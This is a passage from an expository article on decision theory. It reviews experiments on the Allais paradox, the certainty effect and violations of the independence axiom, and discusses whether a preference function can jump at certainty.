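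Gideon Keren and Martijn Willemsen challenged the effect by questioning whether participants had understood the lottery. Someone who reads quickly and thinks that a lottery ticket might win nothing has an ordinary reason to offer less. Simonsohn himself later argued, with Robert Mislavsky, that people pay less for odd transactions whether or not these involve risk. Customers may be suspicious of a shop that tosses a coin, without explaining why, to decide which certificate they get. If either explanation is right, the low offers do not measure how people value the lottery, so they provide little evidence about V.

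### Violations in the opposite direction

Because most people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment chose A, few could violate independence in the opposite way, by choosing B and then C. Many later experiments copied their probabilities. Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, instead chose 45 lotteries spread evenly over the triangle of $10, $20 and $30. In their main experiment, 118 students chose between some of these lotteries and a sure $20. They also chose between the same options mixed with a sure $10, where both original options had the same weight of 75, 50 or 25 percent.

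Students switched to the riskier option in 15 percent of the mixed choices when they had preferred the sure $20, and to the safer option in 39 percent when they had preferred the lottery. Only 34 percent of all violations of independence were in the direction of the certainty effect, and the rest were in the opposite direction.

An expected-utility maximiser with a bonus for certainty should violate independence in only one way, by taking the sure $20 and then the riskier option in all three mixed choices. This pattern made up about 7 percent of the sequences that violated independence. In over three quarters of the violating sequences, students changed their minds between mixed choices, where neither option was certain. Replacing the sure $20 with a gamble that had a 90 percent chance of paying $20 and a 5 percent chance each of paying $10 and $30 made little difference.

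These results count against cautious expected utility and disappointment aversion, because both satisfy negative certainty independence, which rules out the more common kind of violation. They do not count against continuity. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues have also studied the opposite axiom, which allows people to switch after choosing the lottery but not after choosing the sure amount.

The two-to-one ratio may not be stable, however. When Jain and Nielsen repeated the experiment online with 95 new students, the violation rate was 29 percent after a choice of the sure $20 and 24 percent after a choice of the lottery. When the nearly certain option replaced the sure $20, the rates were 19 and 26 percent. Which violation was more common therefore depended on whether the $20 was completely certain, as one would expect if certainty has a special appeal. In another online version, with payoffs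 of $0, $10 and $20, violations that ran against the certainty effect were again more common, at 33 percent compared with 19 percent.

### Preference or noise

People who maximise expected utility but sometimes make mistakes can appear to favour certainty. The difference in expected utility between C and D is only a quarter of that between A and B, so mistakes are more likely in choosing between C and D. Suppose, as economists often do, that the log odds of choosing an option are proportional to how much its expected utility exceeds the alternative's. Someone who chooses A 80 percent of the time will then choose C only about 59 percent of the time. This model cannot explain why most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects chose D, because anyone who chooses A more than half the time should also choose C more than half the time. But it shows that a fall in the share choosing the safer option is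 weak evidence of a preference for certainty.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argue that such choices reveal little about underlying preferences without strong assumptions about noise. They asked 900 people online for valuations instead of choices. If errors are as likely to raise a valuation as to lower it, they should not bias the comparison. The valuations showed no systematic preference that would lead people to choose A and D.

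In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that tests based on valuations are themselves biased and lack predictive power under standard expected-utility assumptions. If they are right, the valuations do not overturn the earlier evidence from choices. The dispute is about how errors enter people's answers, which neither choices nor valuations show directly.

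The effect may also depend on the payoffs and probabilities. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues varied these widely and found patterns that no leading theory fits. The most common pattern includes a preference like choosing A and D, but also the reverse of Allais's original pattern for some probabilities, and a liking for mixtures. The liking for mixtures conflicts with Yang's reading of earlier experiments, which is that people more often dislike them.

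### Violations without any certainty

Honda and Sun (2024), in *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, found changes of preference in choices where neither option was certain. Suppose one lottery gives a 5 percent chance each of $100 and $200, another gives a 10 percent chance of $150, and both otherwise pay nothing. If both lotteries pay $90 instead of nothing, an expected-utility maximiser's preference between them stays the same, because the change adds the same expected utility to both. A rank-dependent agent's preference also stays the same, because $90 is still the lowest payoff in each lottery and the probabilities don't change. A bonus for certainty doesn't apply, since both lotteries are risky.

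Honda and Sun gave 217 people a list of ten choices like this, in which only the shared worst payoff increased from row to row. On this list, 120 people (55.3 percent) switched from one lottery to the other. Honda and Sun calculate that disappointment aversion and cautious expected utility, in their standard risk-averse forms, also predict no switching.

The two lotteries always had the same expected payoff, so many people may have been almost indifferent and switched for no particular reason. The switches were split almost evenly between the two directions, with 63 people switching one way and 57 the other, which supports this explanation. But 84 percent of those who switched also did so on a second list, compared with 41 percent of those who had not switched on the first. Their attitudes to risk may change with the worst payoff or its probability, or some people may simply expect to switch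 somewhere on any list.

Honda and Sun propose that people use different utility functions depending on the chance of a disappointing outcome. In the simplest version, the agent has two utility functions and switches between them when this chance crosses a threshold. Its V can therefore jump at that threshold, far from certainty.

They also cite an experiment by Aluma Dembo and colleagues in which, for the vast majority of subjects, failures to rank options consistently or to respect dominance were more important than violations of independence. If someone's preferences are not transitive, no V can represent them, continuous or otherwise.

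### Why no experiment can establish a jump

A continuous V can fit any finite list of choices that a jump at certainty would explain. Adding lotteries closer to certainty only means that V must be steeper there. In practice, experimenters cannot get very close to certainty, because people make mistakes and may not distinguish 99.9 percent from 100 percent.

It is also unclear whether anything in these experiments was certain. Jain and Nielsen paid each student for one of 68 choices, picked at random, so a choice of a sure $20 had only a 1 in 68 chance of counting. If an agent treated the whole experiment as one lottery, a bonus for certainty would never affect its choices.

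The experimenters have to assume that people consider each choice separately. Jain and Nielsen note that this assumption would imply independence if people also cared only about final probabilities. So if the assumption holds, people who violate independence in such an experiment do not always care only about final probabilities. A function V on lotteries, continuous or not, can represent their preferences only if they always do.

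Better evidence about how people choose would still not settle how an agent ought to choose. The statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, made the same choices as most people when he considered Allais's problem. He decided that his preferences were mistaken and kept the independence axiom. Whether he was right depends on the arguments for independence, not on how many other people make the same choices. Similarly, few people would conclude from the 38 percent who violated dominance that rationality does not require it. Andreoni and Sprenger expect such violations to be less common when people compare the two options directly.
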